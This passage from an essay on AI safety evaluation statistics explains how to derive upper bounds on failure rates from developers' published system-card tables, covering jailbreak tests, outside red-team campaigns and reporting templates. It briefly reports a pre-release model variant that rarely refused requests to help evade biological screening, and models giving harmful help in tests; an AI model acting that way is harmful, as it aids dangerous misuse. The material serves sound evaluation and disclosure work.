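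The remaining hazards can be severe even when the estimated chance of encountering a new kind of hazard is low, because a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million sessions adds almost nothing to that estimate. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each situation by its consequences, but a developer can't assign a weight to a hazard that nobody has thought of.

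## Reading and rewriting the safety tables developers publish

Every method so far needs the number of failures and the number of trials in each category. Developers rarely publish both. The 2026 system cards mostly give percentages, some with a margin of error, so a reader who wants an upper bound often has to work out the counts first. Sometimes only one pair of counts fits the published figures. When more than one pair fits, the resulting upper bounds can differ by a factor of fifty.

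### One rate for sixteen policy areas

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an overall harmless rate of 96.34% ± 0.16% for single harmful requests through the API, across all 16 policy areas and seven languages. The margin is small because the test was large, with about 14,000 responses if "±" means one standard error, or about 53,000 if it means a 95% margin. Both counts are inferred from the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, which is reliable here because either count would mean hundreds of failures.

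That precision applies only to the average. The model failed on 3.66% of requests. If every area has the same number of prompts, it could have failed on 3.66% of requests in each of the sixteen areas, or on 59% in one area and none in the other fifteen. Anthropic says Opus 5 scored below other recent models mainly because of two areas, illegal substances and disordered eating, where some responses gave too much practical detail. But Opus 5 scored only about one percentage point below Claude Opus 4.8, so this doesn't show where most of the failures were. Someone building a service for people with eating disorders would need the counts for that area.

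The result also depends on where people use the model. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, the failure rate was 1.46%, because the system prompt there adds safety instructions. Anthropic rightly reports the two settings separately, and any bound should name the setting it covers.

For multi-turn conversations, Anthropic shows a score for each risk area but warns against comparing the scores, because each area has its own grading rubric. A worst-category bound is still valid despite these differences, but the area with the most failures may simply have the strictest rubric.

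### What a missing sample size costs

Opus 5 scored 100.00% on single harmful requests in the child safety category. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts beside this score, and readers need that number to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The best clue to it is the score of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, which was 99.95% ± 0.05% under the same protocol.

Sonnet 5's margin is as large as its failure rate. With *x* failures in *n* responses, the failure rate is x/n and the standard error is about √x/n, so the two are equal when *x* is 1. If "±" means one standard error, Sonnet 5 failed once in about 2,000 responses. If "±" means 1.96 standard errors, they are equal when *x* is 3.84, which suggests about four failures in 7,700 responses. Anthropic rounded both figures, so the first case could be one failure in about 1,800 to 2,200 responses, and the second could be three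 to five failures in about 6,200 to 9,700.

These sizes are inferences, and another result in the same table fits neither reading of "±". Claude Fable 5 refused 0.12% ± 0.15% of harmless requests about child safety on claude.ai. The interval extends below zero, as the usual formula often does for rare events. But "±" can't mean a simple standard error here, because that can't exceed the observed rate if the model refused at least once. A simple 95% margin would imply about two and a half refusals, which is impossible. Anthropic may have averaged over languages or allowed for related prompts, and either would change the calculation.

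Related prompts matter even more for the bound. Anthropic's API scores combine results with the model's "thinking" mode on and off, and the child-safety scores cover all the tested languages. If each request appeared in seven languages and both modes, it would produce 14 responses. The most cautious approach counts each request once. The table shows the bounds that Opus 5's 100.00% score would then support, assuming it took the same test as Sonnet 5. The last column gives the bound if child safety were one of 16 areas with simultaneous bounds.

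| Meaning of "±" | What counts as a trial | Trials | 95% upper bound | Joint bound for 16 areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% margin | Each response | 7,700 | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| One standard error | Each response | 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.29% |
| 95% margin | Each request, in 14 versions | 550 | 0.54% | 1.0% |
| One standard error | Each request, in 14 versions | 143 | 2.1% | 4.0% |

The highest bound is more than fifty times the lowest. Anthropic could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the number of responses and the number of distinct requests behind them.

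A score just below 100% can be more informative than a perfect one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions. If this is a simple share of independent attempts, at least one attempt succeeded, and there must have been at least 6,667 attempts, because one success in fewer would round to at least 0.02%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is then at most 0.07%, even if the exact number of attempts is unknown. A score of 100.00% doesn't imply a minimum number of attempts, because a model could get it on ten prompts.

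### Attempts by outside testers

Clean results from outside testers need the same scrutiny. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Opus 5's safeguards, with 150 attempts at each of a set of example hacking tasks, and Anthropic reports that the attacker completed none of the tasks. If every attempt started afresh, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 2.0% for a single task. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks beside this result, but if there were ten, the simultaneous 95% upper bound for each would be 3.5%.

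If the attacker learned from its earlier attempts, the 150 attempts at a task count as one trial. One unsuccessful trial gives an upper bound of 95%, which is almost no information. Ten unsuccessful trials, on tasks drawn independently from the same source, would lower the bound to 26%. A reader needs to know whether the attacker started over each time, because this affects the bound much more than the number 150 does.

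Anthropic deserves credit for printing the less flattering results next to Gray Swan's. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, spent about 100 hours on the safeguards and completed one task, using prompts written specifically for that task. A third company, 10a Labs, spent around 16 hours and completed none. Quoting only Gray Swan's result would amount to selecting the clean categories after the test. Hours can't be converted into trials, so the other two results give no upper bound. They would be easier to interpret if the same testers had also spent 16 or 100 hours on a model known to be vulnerable.

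All three companies tested an earlier version of Opus 5. Anthropic is confident that the results represent the final model because its safeguards generally work the same way across versions. That may well be right, but anyone reporting a bound for the released model would have to state it as a further assumption.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a model's refusals can change between versions. SecureBio, an outside tester of biological risks, ran a benchmark of requests for help with evading screening. With OpenAI's separate safety classifiers turned off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

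The early variant is a useful positive control because it shows that a model can comply with these requests, which makes the later refusals stronger evidence than a clean record alone. But the clean record came after OpenAI fixed the problem this benchmark had revealed. If OpenAI had used the benchmark's requests to make the fix, the usual formula would not give a valid bound for new requests. SecureBio also found that every variant with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the early problem was in one layer of protection, not in the product people use.

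### Intervals and significance tests

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is easier to interpret in one respect, because OpenAI states that the bracketed intervals for its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity are 95% confidence intervals. Half of the prompts in each set came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so the test measures more than the model's recall of its training data.

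OpenAI repeats its warning about unrepresentative prompts when describing its tests of protections for teenagers. This helps prevent the natural mistake of multiplying a printed error rate by the number of users. In the card's later section on alignment, OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability. That caution applies equally to every perfect score in a safety table.

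The card is less helpful about a test in which the model sees both text and images. OpenAI says that a regression on hateful content is "not statistically significant", which gives little reassurance without the counts. Suppose an old model had three failures in 500 prompts, like the worst category in the running example, and its successor had 11. The increase would not be significant in a two-sided exact test at the 5% level, although the observed failure rate had nearly quadrupled. The upper bound on the new model's failure rate would be 3.6%.

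In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI says that the model refuses 91.5% of requests on its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests, but as few as 59 could produce both percentages, with 54 and 35 refusals. The upper bound on Astra's failure rate would be 17% with 59 requests and 9.6% with 2,000. The sample size therefore matters mainly for estimating how often Astra fails, since the improvement over the older model is clear either way.

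### What the later cards changed

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports in its summary that the model's multi-turn behavior improved in conversations about biological weapons and got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Reporting results by area is more useful than giving an overall average, because a developer who works in one of those areas knows where to test further.

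The summary also describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but "within the margin of error". Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 300 harmful single-request election prompts and found no failures. If a later model failed on five of 300 such prompts, a two-sided exact test would not find a significant difference between the two models, even though the later model's true failure rate could be as high as 3.5%. A difference "within the margin of error" can therefore be one that many readers would want to know about.

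OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a fall in resistance to jailbreaks among its main findings. OpenAI responded by adjusting the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz praises the company for reporting this plainly and notes that the adjustment only partly fixed the problem. Results from before and after the adjustment also describe different models, so their prompts should not be pooled.

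Anthropic does publish exact counts for some small studies. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, which reports that 13 of 16 participants in one biology exercise said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Although this isn't a failure rate, anyone can use the count to calculate a 95% interval of 54% to 96%, without having to ask what a margin means or how many people took part.

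### Averages in public indexes

Independent testers have begun to publish their own safety scores, often a single number for each model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index based on five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests, and the company developed the fifth to check whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

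That is a sensible way to rank products, but the score is unsuitable as a bound on harm. Suppose refusals count twice as much as helpful answers. One model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones. Another refuses 94.9% and answers 95%. Both score 94.9, although the second gives harmful help 51 times as often. Good results in one hazard category can also offset poor results in another.

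The Artificial Analysis index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction, child abuse or cyberattacks. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index omits bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. A high score therefore supports no claim about those areas.

The index also tests different kinds of system. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own services, but runs open models itself without safety classifiers. This imitates what a determined attacker would face in each case. But Anthropic and OpenAI turn off their production safeguards for many of the tests in their system cards, so a model's failure rate in those tests would differ from its rate in the index even with identical prompts.

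Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker avoids some of these problems by giving rates for a named hazard and a stated unit. It lists a rate of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, but the upper bound on the true rate depends on the number of attempts. Seven successes in 500 independent attempts give an upper bound of 2.6%, while 70 in 5,000 give 1.7%. Anyone quoting the bounds for a model's twelve worst hazards together would also need the Bonferroni correction.

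### Kaur's review and reporting template

The gaps in these tables are typical. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. This is probably the Claude 2 result of four flagged prompts in 328. None of the nine documents gave enough information about how the trials were related.

Her remedy is a template with 22 entries, which a developer would complete for each model and hazard category before using a clean result in a safety argument. The most important entries for an upper bound are simple:

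| Entry | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The category and the threat it represents |
| Method | A fixed set of prompts, an adaptive campaign or something else |
| Trial | Whether a prompt, a campaign or a repeated run counts as one trial |
| Counts | The exact number of trials and failures, in the same unit |
| Repetition | The number of responses per prompt and the correlation within clusters |
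| Bounds | An exact 95% bound from the raw counts, and a second bound that models the clusters |

Other entries cover the strength of the evidence. The developer states in advance the smallest difference the test should detect, and reports the result's likelihood ratio and the threshold it had to meet. It also reports how often the procedure elicits harmful output from unsafe models and from acceptably safe ones. Further entries describe how the test prompts differ from real traffic and how reliably the model still refuses when faced with reworded prompts and new types of attack. If a hazard is too rare for any feasible benchmark to measure, the developer would say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

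Kaur argues that laboratories already have all the data needed to complete the template. This is true of the counts, which any developer has on the day of the test, but it is harder to believe of the success rate against acceptably safe models, which Kaur herself calls difficult to estimate. A developer who can't complete every entry should still publish the ones in the table above, because readers can do most of the remaining arithmetic themselves.

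The template needs two more entries to support a joint claim. The first should state the joint claim and how the developer divided the error allowance across categories, because completing the template for twelve categories gives only twelve separate 95% bounds. The second should give the share of harmful responses that the grader misses. For a campaign, a positive control can reveal this share indirectly, because each success the grader misses lowers the measured success rate. For a fixed set of prompts, the developer has to report the grader's sensitivity separately.

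Kaur also wants developers to register their categories, sampling methods and decision rules before testing. Independent bodies would keep some test prompts private and judge whether an evaluation's design supports the developer's claim.

### From counts to a publishable statement

To turn the running example into a statement it could publish, the company first chooses its claim. Suppose it doesn't know which hazards its customers care about, so it commits in writing to publishing simultaneous 95% bounds for all twelve categories, whatever the test shows.

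It then runs 500 prompts in each category and finds four failures in total. From the raw counts, the upper bound on the failure rate in a category with no failures is 0.60% on its own and 1.09% as part of the joint claim.

The bounds also need correcting for similar prompts and for harmful responses the grader misses. Suppose each category has the 50 clusters of ten rewordings from the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.1. The 500 prompts then count as about 263 independent prompts, and the separate bound for a clean category is 1.13%. If the grader catches 90% of harmful responses, dividing by 0.9 raises the bound to about 1.3%. Adding the Bonferroni correction for twelve categories raises it to about 2.3%, almost four times the figure at the start.

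When a category has failures, the effective-size method scales down the failure count in the same proportion as the number of prompts. One failure in 500 prompts becomes about half a failure in 263, and the beta formula for the exact bound also works with fractional counts.

| Category | Failures in 500 prompts | Joint bound from raw counts | Joint bound with both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten clean categories | 0 | 1.09% | 2.3% |
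| The category with one failure | 1 | 1.52% | 2.8% |
| The category with three failures | 3 | 2.23% | 3.6% |

In the published version, every category should have its own row and its name.

The corrected bounds are approximate because they use the effective sample size. The beta-binomial model, which Kaur prefers, gives a bound of about 1.7% instead of 2.3% for a clean category in the joint claim. The company could publish either number if it explained the method, but the higher one seems better for a safety claim.

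If the grader's 90% is an estimate from 100 labeled harmful responses, the company also has to split its 5% error allowance between the grader and the twelve categories. An even split raises the clean-category bound from 2.3% to 2.8%, assuming the grader is equally sensitive in every category.

If the company treats the 90% as known, its statement could read:

> Before testing, the company committed to publishing an upper bound on the failure rate in each of 12 hazard categories, whatever the results. It tested the release version of the model through the API, without additional safety filters. Each category had 50 independently chosen requests, each in ten wordings, and the model answered each of these 500 prompts once. An automated grader flagged possible failures, and a person checked every flag. The company found no failures in ten categories, one in the eleventh and three in the twelfth.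 With about 95% confidence for all categories together, the failure rate is at most 2.3% in each of the ten, 2.8% in the eleventh and 3.6% in the twelfth. These bounds assume that the grader catches 90% of failures in every category and that the correlation between wordings of the same request is 0.1, based on an earlier model. The bounds apply to new requests from the same source as the test prompts. They do not cover people who adapt their requests or try repeatedly, or estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

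This is longer than a row of percentages, but most of the text would be the same for every model. The company could print it once above the table and update only the counts, the version and the bounds.

If the company had instead committed to publishing only the worst-category bound, the figure would be about 2.4% with both corrections. It can't switch to this claim after seeing the results just because 2.4% sounds better than 3.6%.

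### Wordings that claim too much

A company can report its counts correctly and still describe them misleadingly. The left column shows some tempting descriptions of the running example, and the right column shows what the company could say after making both corrections.

| Overclaim | Supportable wording |
|---|---|
| "The model never fails in ten of the 12 categories." | The company found no failures in ten categories. The failure rate in each is at most about 2.3%. |
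| "In each clean category, the failure rate is below 0.6%, with 95% confidence." | With approximately 95% confidence for all 12 categories together, the rate in each clean category is at most about 2.3%. |
| "The model responds safely 99.93% of the time." | The company confirmed four harmful responses in 6,000 tests, three of them in one category. |
| "There is a 95% probability that all the bounds are true." | The method gives 12 true bounds in about 95% of evaluations or more, if its assumptions hold. |
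| "No category was significantly above the 1% limit." | The test does not show that any category is within the 1% limit. |

The 99.93% figure accurately describes the test, but the test doesn't support reading "of the time" as a rate for real use, because users' requests don't arrive in twelve equal groups.

Both sentences in the last row are true of the same data. Three failures in 500 are too few to show that a category is over a 1% limit. But after the corrections, even the separate bound for a category with no failures is about 1.3%, so no category has passed. To bring the joint bound for a category with no failures down to 1%, the company would need to test 116 requests in ten wordings each, or 1,160 prompts, without a failure. It could get the same bound from 607 unrelated prompts, so writing new requests instead of rewording the same ones would cut the testing in every category by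 almost half.
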